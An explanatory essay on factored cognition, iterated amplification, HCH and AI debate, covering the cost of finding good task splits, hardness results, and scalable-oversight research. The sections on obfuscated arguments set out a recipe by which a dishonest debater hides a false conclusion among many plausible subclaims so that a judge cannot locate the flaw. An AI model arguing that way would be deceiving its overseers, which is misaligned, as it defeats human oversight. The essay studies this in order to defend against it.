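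The best argument that splitting can be easy is that H may not need to see all of the material. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone might be able to split a question that comes with a hundred-page design document without reading all of it, even though answering the question requires the whole document. In the seating example, H halves the number of moves without looking at any cards. In the 2018 experiments, neither H nor its imitator H′ saw the full set of facts. *F* can therefore be very small when the form of the question determines the split.

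The argument is weaker when the right place to split a task depends on the material. A hundred-page transit plan is easy to divide by chapter, but one copy can assess the track layout while another assesses the timetable only if the timetable doesn't depend too much on the layout. Finding that out may require reading most of the plan.

### Asking for an approach

If H can't see a good split, H can ask a copy to find one. Ought suggests starting with a question such as "What approach should we take?" and then asking another copy to carry out the answer. A larger budget for the first question can change the approach completely. Ought thinks factored cognition needs this kind of reasoning to compete with other ways of solving hard problems.

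Ought notes that a system of questions and subquestions can run any algorithm. So if the system fails on a problem, the people in it, who each have only a short time to work, must have failed to come up with the right program. On this view, finding a split is the main obstacle, at least when computation is plentiful.

Delegating the search for a split leads to a regress. "What approach should we take?" may be too hard to answer directly, and then H needs an approach to finding approaches, and so on. The simplest way out is for somebody to answer from habit. Asked how to compare two transit designs, most planners would say "list the costs and benefits" without any search. This ends the regress, but all the subtasks below then depend on how good that habit is.

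A budget also ends the regress. In Ought's system, each question comes with a budget that the person who receives it can divide among subquestions. Suppose that H has 1,000 hours for the transit question and allows 100 hours for finding an approach, 10 hours for finding a way to search for one, and so on, with a tenth as much time at each level. The fourth level gets 6 minutes, which is less than the 15 minutes that Ought gives as an example of one person's working time. The searching adds about 111 hours in total, or 11%. The budget guarantees that the search stops, but not that it succeeds. If a good approach takes 500 hours to find, the team will use up its 100 hours and then work with a poor one.

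Reuse makes a longer search worthwhile. An approach that takes 100 hours to find and saves 40 hours per question gives a net saving from the third question onward. X can also learn to suggest approaches, but only once the team has found some good ones without its help.

### A good split has to exist, and someone has to find it

The same problem arises in HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Suppose Hugh wants to establish a claim. He can split it into smaller claims, plus the further claim that together they imply the first. For many difficult questions there may be a tree of such splits that ends in claims Hugh can check himself, but HCH gives the right answer only if the copies of Hugh find that tree or another one as good.

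*Debate*, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, demands less of the human. In an idealised version, one debater gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to challenge, and they continue until the judge can check what remains. With perfect play, honest answers win as long as a suitable tree of claims exists, because finding it is the debater's job. HCH would be in a similar position if it had a *decomposition oracle*, an imaginary adviser that gives the right split for every question. Debate still requires a search for good splits, and the developer has to train a debater capable of it.

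Christiano and colleagues call the hand-written program in their 2018 experiments a "decomposition oracle". Their results therefore come from a system that already has an adviser on how to split tasks, which HCH lacks.

Sceptics about HCH can grant that good trees exist and still doubt that Hugh would find them. People get better at splitting problems as they learn about a subject, and they often replace the concepts they started with. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook can do an exercise using ideas they formed while doing earlier ones. Each copy of Hugh starts fresh, and everything it learns has to fit into the questions and answers it exchanges with other copies.

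HCH could try every split. How much work this takes depends on whether Hugh can recognise a good split before anyone answers its parts. Suppose each question has ten candidate splits with two parts each, and the tree is ten levels deep. If Hugh can recognise the good split by looking, he examines ten candidates at each of 1,023 questions, or 10,230 in total. If he has to carry out all ten and compare the results, each question leads to 20 others instead of two, and the number of leaves rises from 1,024 to about 10 trillion. He also needs some way to tell which of the ten answers is right.

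People who are more hopeful about HCH reply that the tree can be enormous. A binary tree with 100 levels contains about 10³⁰ people, and procedures that would be absurd for a small group may be practical at that scale. With perfect distillation, about 99 rounds would be enough to approximate this tree. Even if imperfect distillation required a hundred times as many, the number would still be manageable.

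However, searching for splits uses up such a tree quickly. If every question requires carrying out ten candidate splits, 10³⁰ leaves allow about 23 levels instead of 100. With a thousand candidates, they allow about nine. The reply works for problems that need few levels once someone has the right splits, or where a distilled model can learn to skip the failed attempts.

Reusing people's past actions takes less work. Ought proposes storing each action a person takes and repeating it whenever the same situation comes up, which helps with routine steps such as going through a list item by item. A model could then learn to imitate people in situations that are similar but not identical. In a separate project, Ought found it difficult even to predict people's judgments, so in 2018 this kind of imitation was hoped for but not established.

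These replies also make the idea hard to test. People who expect HCH to work at a vast scale don't necessarily expect a small group, without extra tricks, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook none of them has read. If such a group failed, that would be only weak evidence against HCH, though it would still be evidence against using a small team today.

### Choosing the best split is provably hard

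Computer scientists have studied the cost of choosing a split in settings where they can measure it exactly. They call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

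*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares the computation needed for planning with the computation needed to choose subgoals for it. Its planner has to find the best move towards a goal from every position on a map. It goes over all positions repeatedly, and on simple maps each pass finds the best move for positions one step further from the goal. In a corridor of 100 squares, the planner needs 100 passes to reach the far end. Making the 51st square a subgoal, with a ready-made route from there to the goal, splits the corridor in two. The planner can then work outwards from the goal and the subgoal at once, and needs only 50 passes.

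"Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time" examines which ready-made routes would shorten planning most. One version of the problem is to find the fewest routes that let planning finish within a given number of passes. The other is to choose a given number of routes so that planning takes the fewest passes. Both are NP-hard, even if every move has a certain outcome, while planning itself takes only polynomial time in the number of positions. Choosing the best routes is therefore harder than the planning they are meant to speed up, unless P = NP.

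The proof uses *set cover*, a known NP-hard problem in which the task is to pick as few overlapping groups as possible so that everyone belongs to at least one of them. Jinnai and colleagues turn this into a map where each person is one step from every group they belong to and each group is two steps from the goal, so every person is three steps from the goal. A ready-made route from a group to the goal brings all its members within two steps. The planner can then finish in two passes with *k* routes only if *k* groups cover everyone. A fast way to choose routes would therefore also solve set cover quickly.

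Settling for a nearly optimal set helps only a little. When every move's outcome is certain, Jinnai and colleagues can find a set in polynomial time that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. They prove that no polynomial-time method can do much better unless P = NP. When chance affects the moves, the best possible guarantee is only slightly better than taking every candidate route. Their algorithms must first solve the original planning problem to measure how far each position is from the goal, so *F* contains *D*. They therefore describe the algorithms as impractical for planning and recommend them for evaluating methods that need less computation.

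Choosing subgoals one at a time can also miss the best split. In one example with six positions, the best single starting point is not part of the best pair. H can't always improve a split step by step, because the right first cut may depend on how many more cuts will follow.

Simple rules still did well in tests by Jinnai and colleagues. On a grid of 11 by 11 squares divided into four rooms, an exhaustive search with a ten-minute limit could handle sets of at most four routes. The best starting points were close to bottlenecks, the squares that lie on unusually many shortest paths, such as doorways. Routes from the bottlenecks worked almost as well, especially when there were few routes. This result somewhat overstates how good the rule is, because they tried every subset of the four bottleneck routes and reported the best.

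Another line of research concerns problems whose parts affect one another. The transit planners' problem can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each decision and a line between any two decisions that interact. A *tree decomposition* sorts the decisions into overlapping groups and arranges these in a tree. Any two interacting decisions must appear together in at least one group, and the groups that share a decision must be connected in the tree, so neighbouring groups only need to agree on the decisions they share. The *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest group, in the decomposition that makes this group as small as possible.

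A low treewidth can save a great deal of work. Fifty yes-or-no decisions have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. If a tree decomposition has at most 50 groups of at most five decisions, each group has at most 32 combinations. The total is then at most 1,600, plus the work of keeping neighbouring groups consistent.

But computing the treewidth is itself NP-hard. Bodlaender, Bonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs (and related results)*, proved that this is true even if every point has exactly three lines. A task in which each decision interacts with only three others can therefore still be hard to divide in the best way. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (2024) showed that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. Researchers had long been unable to prove this from P ≠ NP alone.

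Finding the fewest levels in which the splits can be arranged is also NP-complete if each level removes one decision from every remaining piece. This minimum is called the *treedepth*. According to *Weighted Treedepth is NP-complete on Graphs of Bounded Degree* (2025), a version in which some decisions weigh more than others is NP-complete even if the lines form a tree.

Tasks that do split well are a more encouraging case. For any fixed number *k*, a polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a graph has treewidth at most *k*, as *On the treewidth of triangulated 3-manifolds* (2017) summarises. The time can rise steeply as *k* grows, but a search for very small groups is feasible. *F* therefore tends to be lowest for the tasks that gain most from splitting.

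All these hardness results are about finding the best split, or one close to it, in the worst case. Amplification only needs a useful split for the questions that come up, and a rule such as "cut at the doorways" may provide one. But if P ≠ NP, the results rule out a fast general method that always finds the best split, so H has to rely on rules that sometimes fail. They also give reason to doubt that choosing a split is always easier than doing the task, even though it is only preparation.

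### How people choose subgoals

People split tasks every day without solving NP-hard problems first. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. Someone walking from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café because that route is easier to work out, even if it is slightly longer. Their model scores each plan by the number of steps in the route plus the time needed to find it, and a good subgoal keeps this total low on average over all the trips a person might make.

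Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the planner searches. On a simple grid, a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, which may well reach the goal without passing through the halfway point. H therefore has to know something about how X works to choose a good split.

Correa and colleagues compared several theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places, then tested people on 30 of them. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, the researchers kept the 806 who navigated reasonably efficiently. Each participant first made 60 trips in one network, 30 of them between places with no direct connection. During a trip, participants could see only the connections from their current place, but they could see the whole map after every four trips. Then, for each of ten journeys, they chose a place to visit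 along the way and named a subgoal if they would use one.

The model based on planning cost predicted people's choices better than two rival theories, one in which people look for structure in the network and one in which they look for compact descriptions of good routes. But a simple rule predicted the choices even better: pick places that lie on many shortest paths, as in the grid experiments. In the 2022 preprint, Correa and colleagues scored each theory by how much it improved on random guessing in predicting the subgoals people named. The rule scored 5,598, the planning-cost model 5,183, and the two rival theories 3,930 and 3,679. The planning-cost model assumes that people search all short routes before longer ones. When a random walk replaced that search, the model scored only 687, so the support for the theory depends heavily on which search method it assumes.

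The experiment gives good evidence that people choose subgoals that would reduce the computation needed for planning, but weaker evidence that these subgoals saved them effort. People who used subgoals more took somewhat shorter routes, but Correa and colleagues found no link between subgoal use and how long a trip took. When several routes were equally short, 75.4% of the time people took one that passed through the subgoal they later chose, compared with 70.5% expected by chance.

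The experiment also doesn't show that people calculate which subgoal is best. With eight places there are 56 possible trips, and scoring every place as a subgoal for every trip takes up to 448 evaluations before the first trip begins. Correa and colleagues say that a brute-force search for the best split takes more computation than solving the task. Even applying the simple rule exactly requires the shortest paths for all trips. The researchers suggest that people might estimate it from memory, by noticing which places they often pass through, or learn the value of subgoals over many related tasks.

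Either way, the person finds the split through experience they have gathered anyway. The participants had made 60 trips before anyone asked them about subgoals. A copy of Hugh who gets an unfamiliar question has no such experience to draw on.

### Deriving a split from constraints

Another option is to calculate the split. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACONIC, a system that describes a task as a set of constraints and uses a tree decomposition to decide which constraints a language model should look at together. In the paper's example, a secretary's scheduling problem, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. She and Charlie are both free in the morning and afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. If the model books Charlie for the afternoon, it leaves no time for Bob, so the decomposition has to keep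 track of how the two meetings interact.

Zhou and colleagues first tested ACONIC on SAT-Bench, a collection of logic puzzles written as stories. The model fills in true or false for each variable over several rounds. In the ordinary version, it sees all the conditions in every round. With ACONIC, it sees only a group of conditions that includes one its current answer violates. ACONIC raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama 3 70B, both now old models. In both versions a single model keeps the whole story and its answers so far, so the test shows that a model benefits from a narrower focus, but not that separate copies could solve the parts and combine them.

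On a smaller sample, which covered a wide range of treewidths, Zhou and colleagues also counted tokens:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.95% | 24,179 |
| Generic split into separate subquestions | 21.95% | 129,201 |
| Exploring several lines of reasoning (Tree of Thoughts) | 26.82% | 209,976 |
| ACONIC | 29.27% | 19,247 |

The generic split used more than five times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning and solved no more puzzles. ACONIC used about 20% fewer tokens and solved more. This illustrates how much the choice of split can matter, although the saving in tokens is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. The sample seems to be small, since the percentages fit 9, 11 and 12 correct answers out of 41. If those are the counts, ACONIC beat Tree of Thoughts by one puzzle. On the full set with Llama, its lead over Tree of Thoughts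 was also narrow, at 36.5% to 34.8%.

The second test was Spider, in which a model translates questions in plain English into database queries. The hard part is often connecting the right tables. For example, a question may mention only singers and concerts, but answering it also requires a third table that records who sang where. ACONIC, which gives the model a few connected tables at a time, reached 56.09% accuracy, compared with 50.68% for Tree of Thoughts. A final agent merged the fragments and corrected small errors, which may account for part of the improvement.

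The token counts leave out most of *F*. SAT-Bench generates each story from a logical formula and supplies both the formula and a key that links it to the story. In Spider, the database designers had already recorded which tables refer to each other. Zhou and colleagues computed the tree decompositions with SageMath, a standard mathematics program that offers both quick approximations and exact methods. Neither test required anyone to translate an ordinary question into constraints, so the results don't show how much work that would take.

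When such a translation is complete, it can make the split unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint solver could solve the SAT-Bench puzzles directly and that a simple path-finding algorithm could connect the tables in Spider. They add that many practical problems are hard to translate completely because the question is ambiguous or the relevant context is vague. A task clear enough for the method may therefore also be clear enough for ordinary software to solve without a language model.

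The method would be more valuable where someone can say which parts of a problem interact but no program can work out the answers. A database fits this description when its tables are well documented and the questions about them are vague. Its designers record the connections between tables once, and that record can be used for every later question. The transit system might also fit, since planners know that maintenance costs depend on ridership long before they can put a figure on either. Listing the connections takes far less work than translating the whole problem into logic, but it requires people who know the subject. If they overlook the link between maintenance and ridership, the tree decomposition may put the two in separate groups, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

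## When the parts are no easier than the whole

A split that is easy to find can still be useless. A planner could split "Which transit design is better?" into "Which is better on weekdays?" and "Which is better at weekends?" in a few seconds. But each part takes nearly as much knowledge as the original question, so X is no closer to an answer.

Recursion works only if every split lowers some measure of difficulty. In the seating example, the measure is the number of moves, which falls by at least half at every split until one move is left. A whole number can't keep falling forever, so the splitting must end. The answers are right as long as the cards are right and H combines the replies correctly at every level.

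In amplification, the measure of difficulty has to reflect what H and X can do, which may depend little on the question's length. A question has level 0 if H can answer it alone, and level *k* if the best split leaves parts of level at most *k* − 1. X can learn level-0 questions in the first round, level-1 questions in the second, and so on. Although the cost of a split depends on all its parts, a single part with no level is enough to make it fail. If every split of a question has such a part, the question has no level either, and X never learns to answer it this way.

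In the shortest-path task from the 2018 experiments, the questions don't get easier, but the error in X's guess falls from round to round, so the task isn't a real exception.

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano considers limits that come from the solver. He calls a measure of ability an *obstruction* if amplification cannot always raise it. In his example, a person's brain holds a random yes-or-no answer for every string of zeros and ones, and the only way to get an answer is to read the string to that person, one digit per second. Someone with an hour can take in 3,600 digits. A million copies with an hour each still can't give the answer for a string of 3,601 digits, because the answers for shorter strings carry no information about it. The example shows that a limit on each copy can become a limit on the whole team, though real tasks are not random like this.

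### Searching for a factor

Suppose a solver is asked whether 10,403 is the product of two smaller numbers. It can try dividing 10,403 by every number from 2 to 101. It can stop there because two factors above 101 would multiply to at least 102 × 102, or 10,404. Only the last of these 100 divisions succeeds, showing that 10,403 is 101 × 103.

Ten copies could take ten numbers each and finish in a tenth of the time, but together they would still do 100 divisions. In the break-even condition, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ add up to exactly *D*, so any overhead makes splitting a loss. Cutting the ranges down to single numbers makes each part trivial but doesn't change this, because the number of parts rises at the same rate as their difficulty falls.

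With large numbers, this makes the task impossible. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, and the smaller prime could be anywhere up to about 10³⁰⁸. If a billion billion copies shared the search, each would still have about 10²⁹⁰ numbers to try. Mathematicians know better methods than trying every number, but none is fast enough in general, and RSA encryption relies on this.

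We shouldn't expect distillation to help either. If X learned to tell reliably whether a range contains a factor, H could use each answer to halve the remaining range and find the smaller prime after about 1,024 questions. A model that could answer the parts could therefore factor the number. In the seating example, X could learn a pattern from short runs of moves that also worked for longer ones. Nobody knows of a similar pattern that would carry over from short ranges to long ones.

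The parts here are much harder than the whole. A computer can quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime by running a primality test, which does not look for factors. Splitting "Is this number prime?" into ranges of possible factors turns a question whose answer is known into a set of questions that nobody can answer.

### All the difficulty in one part

A split can also leave several trivial parts and one that contains almost the whole task. Suppose the transit question takes 1,000 hours to answer directly. The planning office splits it into ten parts, and nine of them, such as drawing the maps and adding up builders' quotes, take 2 hours each. The tenth, deciding which design serves the city better, takes 982 hours. After 18 hours the office can report that it has finished nine of the ten parts, though 98% of the work remains.

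The hours add up to 1,000, so with 20 hours of overhead the split takes 1,020 hours. If nobody at the office can spend more than 100 hours on a question, the split also produces no answer, because the tenth part, like the original question, takes too long for any one person.

The office could split the tenth part in the same way and take another 18 hours off it. It would need 50 such splits to get the remaining core down to 100 hours, and at 20 hours of overhead each, these would add another 1,000 hours, doubling the work. This is a milder version of the earlier case in which parts barely shrink, since only one part at each level needs splitting again.

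H can test for this by imagining that someone has already answered all the easy parts. If the task would still take almost as long, H hasn't found a useful split yet. The test requires a rough idea of how long each part will take, and people often don't have one for the part that takes longest. For example, the wording of "decide which design is better" doesn't show that it takes 491 times as long as "draw the maps".

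### Concepts that take time to learn

Ought gives the example of an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. This seems particularly hard to split because people who each have 15 minutes must work on it without the preparation a student would have from the first half of the book.

Take an exercise about groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged. The exercise is to show that in a group of seven elements, combining any element other than the identity with itself again and again eventually produces all seven. A mathematician might split it like this:

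- Show that the elements produced in this way form a smaller group within the group, or *subgroup*.
- Show that the size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group.
- Conclude that the subgroup has seven elements, because only 1 and 7 divide 7 and it contains more than the identity.

The exercise doesn't mention subgroups, but all three parts depend on them. The second part is a well-known theorem, and its usual proof introduces another concept. Someone who has never studied groups is no better off with the parts than with the exercise, and may be worse off.

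H can include a definition of "subgroup" in each question. The definition is often enough for someone to check a step, but less often enough to think of one, which takes the practice the student got from earlier exercises. If a student needs 150 hours to get halfway through the book, 600 people with 15 minutes each can spend the same total time reading it, but none of them will understand groups the way the student does.

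Another possibility is to split the exercise so finely that nobody needs the concepts. Each person then checks whether one line of symbols follows from another by a fixed rule. These parts are easy, but there may be a huge number of them, and somebody still has to decide which lines to write. Ought suggests something in between, in which people record in detail what each statement in the relevant pages means, so that others can later ask whether one statement implies another. Stuhlmüller, who gave Ought's talk, said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to replace the student's learning with an explicit process.

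Christiano's own example is harder. He imagines people who have never encountered calculus and work for only one day each having to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Possibly nothing one of them could read in a day would make them understand the theory. The understanding then has to be spread over many people, none of whom has it, yet they still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thinks the most interesting obstruction is concepts that are slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand, and that ordinary ways of collaborating mostly don't address it.

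A system of questions and answers can run any algorithm, so in principle the team could get around this by simulating a learner, a program that studies physics for years while each person carries out a few of its steps. But then the people would be following instructions whose purpose they don't understand. Ought wants to use human reasoning because a person endorses every step, and endorsing "copy this digit to the next column" doesn't mean endorsing the program's conclusion.

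Iterated amplification has an advantage over HCH here because X keeps what it learns from one round of training to the next. X could gradually form the concept of a subgroup, as the student does, even if no person on the team has it. But it can only learn the concept from answers that the team produces without it, and there have to be enough of these answers at each level of difficulty. X may then use concepts that H can't follow, and H would need some way to tell whether X's answers are right.

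### When one part resists every split

Sceptics about factored cognition accept that many tasks split well. Factories divide production along an assembly line, and competitive markets divide it among companies without anybody planning the whole. The sceptics object to using splitting as the main way to make advanced AI safe. People would then have to split every hard problem that comes up, then its parts, and so on, and a single subproblem they cannot split would defeat the approach.

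If a project depends on 1,000 subproblems, and people have a 99.9% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, the chance that they can solve all of them is about 37%. If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of solving all of them is about 0.004%.

The best reply is that the objection assumes there is only one way to do the project. A part that nobody can split does no harm if somebody can answer it whole, or if H can choose another split that avoids it. If there were three independent ways, each with a 37% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 75%. X also learns to answer more questions directly as training goes on, so a part that blocks the team in one round may be one that X can answer directly ten rounds later.

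How much this reply helps depends on whether the alternatives avoid the same difficulty. Every way of writing the relativity textbook requires an explanation of curved spacetime, so a hundred different outlines may all fail at the same point. For the transit question, a planner who can't forecast ridership directly might look at comparable cities, survey residents or run a small trial, and these methods are much more independent of one another. The sceptics are right that examples of successful splits don't settle the matter. A few problems that people can't split don't settle it either, unless every way of doing the task runs into one of them.

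A team that knows it is stuck can say so. The developer has then spent resources on a search that found nothing, but has not trained X on a wrong answer. The danger is greater when every part seems to have a good answer but the conclusion is false.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this happens in debate and calls it the *obfuscated arguments* problem. One debater defends a false answer by splitting it into many plausible claims. Both debaters can know that the answer is false, and so that at least one of the claims is false, without being able to find which one.

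Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, and offers a primality test together with a proof that the test is always right. The dishonest debater says that it has none. In a slightly simplified form, the dishonest argument goes as follows:

1. There is no prime factor below some number *x*.
2. There is no prime factor between *x* and the square root of RSA-2048.
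3. Therefore there is no prime factor at all.

The dishonest debater chooses *x* so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that claim 1 or claim 2 is false but has to guess which. Whichever claim they pick, the dishonest debater splits that claim's range in two again. By the time the judge has a single number to check, it is almost certainly not a factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

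The dishonest debater can meanwhile claim that the honest proof must contain an error, without knowing where. The judge then hears two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it hides a mistake. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. They worry about arguments where no such explanation is available.

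They also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater, who looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. For example, someone defending an unrealistically low price for a transit line might claim that the tunnel will take only two years to build. The debater then uses the same method to argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

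Formal logic shows why the flaw becomes so hard to find. Let *F* here be a false statement, rather than the cost of finding a split, and write *A* ⇒ *F* for "if *A* is true, so is *F*". The debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Exactly one of these is false. The debater then picks two more such statements, *B* and *C*, and splits each claim again:

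- Claim 1: *B* ⇒ *A*
- Claim 2: (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
- Claim 3: *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- Claim 4: (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

Claims 1 and 2 together imply *A*, claims 3 and 4 together imply *A* ⇒ *F*, and so the four together imply *F*. But one of them is always false:

| If *A* is | and | then the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| False | *B* is true | Claim 1 |
| False | *B* is false | Claim 2 |
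| True | *C* is true | Claim 3 |
| True | *C* is false | Claim 4 |

Someone who doesn't know whether *A*, *B* and *C* are true has a one in four chance of picking the false claim. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 100 at random finds the false one less than 10% of the time.

### What the human debates found

Barnes and Christiano wanted to see whether debate works when people play the AI systems, not to study this problem. A debate needs only three people, while simulating an HCH tree with 30 questions takes 30, because nobody may know what happens elsewhere in the tree. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes explained that the debaters knew more physics than the judges, who were online workers. To get judges who were attentive but still needed help, the researchers accepted only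 those who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The debaters argued about physics problems about things like an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or exploiting ambiguous wording, but they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every question they studied, and the only way to find the flaw was to look at every claim.

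The honest arguments did not look very different. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. At the bottom, the two sides often disagreed very little. The largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

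This evidence is informal, since the researchers published example arguments rather than success rates. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they did. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. The examples show that people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, without cryptography, but not how often trained AI systems would do so or whether better honest arguments were available.

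### Why amplification may have the same problem

H can choose a split with questions that X can't answer correctly, even though amplification has no opponent who wants H to fail. X may give plausible answers anyway. In a reply under their post, Barnes describes such a split as the equivalent of an obfuscated argument. A tree with a bad split and a wrong answer can look just like one with a good split and a right answer, unless someone unpacks the whole tree.

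Distillation was supposed to avoid unpacking the whole tree. The original hope for both methods was that people could trust an enormous argument after a few well-chosen checks. Barnes and Christiano now think that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. Such arguments can still be too long for a person to read unaided, but they may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano describe this as a possible quantitative limitation. For amplification, it would mean that the amount of checking has to grow with the size of the tree.

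The limitation affects some kinds of knowledge more than others. An engineer who has seen hundreds of bridge designs may be 90% sure that one is faulty but unable to write down steps that a layperson could check. A trained model might have a lot of knowledge like this. If H asks it to justify such a judgment step by step, a question that was easy for the model can become hard, because the steps may have nothing to do with how the model reached its conclusion, and it may be unable to find a mistake in its own justification.

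### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to give up recursion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, *doubly-efficient debate*, in which a debater has to write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. The opponent can then point to any step. The honest debater no longer has to guess where an opponent's vague claim might fail, so it can win with limited computation.

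Doubly-efficient debate removes obfuscation by having a debater write out the whole argument tree, so it can be used only when the full argument is short enough to write. For a piece of software, the full argument would be complete documentation of how and why every part works, with answers to any plausible criticism. In a recursive debate, the debaters would write out only the few parts they disagree about.

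### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate repeats on that subclaim until it reaches one a human can judge. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named the right direction.

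Bob can now handle a flaw he can't find. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If Alice again hides a flaw among ten subclaims at the next level, his estimate there is off by only about one point. Alice gains very little, because she can't show that Bob is badly wrong without knowing where the flaw is.

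Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities in which Alice detects almost no errors, using not much more computation than she does. In the proof, Bob adjusts his probabilities step by step wherever Alice could still exploit them. The bound on his computation includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each split. This factor is 128 for two parts, 163,840 for five, and over 10 billion for ten, so each split has to have few parts.

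This protection has a drawback for honest provers, because Bob can attack a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. If an argument has 100 steps that all have to be true, he can claim that exactly one is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. His estimates then imply that the conclusion is certainly false, although each is off by only one percentage point.

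The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*. Suppose each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being changed, and the changes may be correlated in any way. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. The argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such a delicate argument with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappears, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion changes at most 4% of the time, however many studies there are.

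Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion in her split. If she can, and the split is stable, she wins against any Bob. Bob may lie for several rounds, but the last round uses a human judgment, and the rewards grow each round so that Alice's final gain outweighs her earlier losses.

But her guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. It is 1/ρ raised to the power of one more than the number of levels. An argument of 1,024 steps, halved ten times, has a ρ of 2 at each split, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. Bob's probabilities have to be at least that precise for the training signal to be reliable. The bound on his effort grows with the square of the precision, which alone multiplies the bound by about 4 million. Writing out all 1,024 steps would take less work. Prover-estimator debate saves work when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, as it can be when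 several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

The first version of the theory defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one subclaim given others, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim, as in the definition above.

### Does this solve the problem?

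Barnes objects that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem she and Christiano originally raised, which was how to tell honest but complicated arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. The new method can't do this when an argument is unstable, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so it rejects both kinds. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting any argument that might contain a hidden flaw, so the difficulty was to accept true conclusions as well.

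The method's developers answer that it fails safely. A correct but unstable argument loses, which makes the system less useful, but a dishonest prover gains no advantage from obfuscation. The honest prover also needs only one stable split, and training rewards it for finding one. They add that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right. The physics debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

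Both sides have a point because they have different aims. The proof is a real advance towards not rewarding false answers, at least for debaters that fit its assumptions. Whether debate can also reveal everything a model knows depends on how often true conclusions have a stable argument that people can follow, and nobody has measured this. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translated text may have no such argument for its choice of a word.

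*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies stability under another name, fractional block sensitivity, and proposes a new debate protocol. Experiments lag behind the theory. Many since 2020 have used language models as debaters and judges, and some found that debate improves judgments on standard questions, but they were generally too small to show how often obfuscation occurs. One proposed experiment would show debaters a textbook proof and have them argue about whether it relies on a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. This would test whether debaters can find stable arguments about what makes a proof natural, a question that checking the proof step by step does little to answer.

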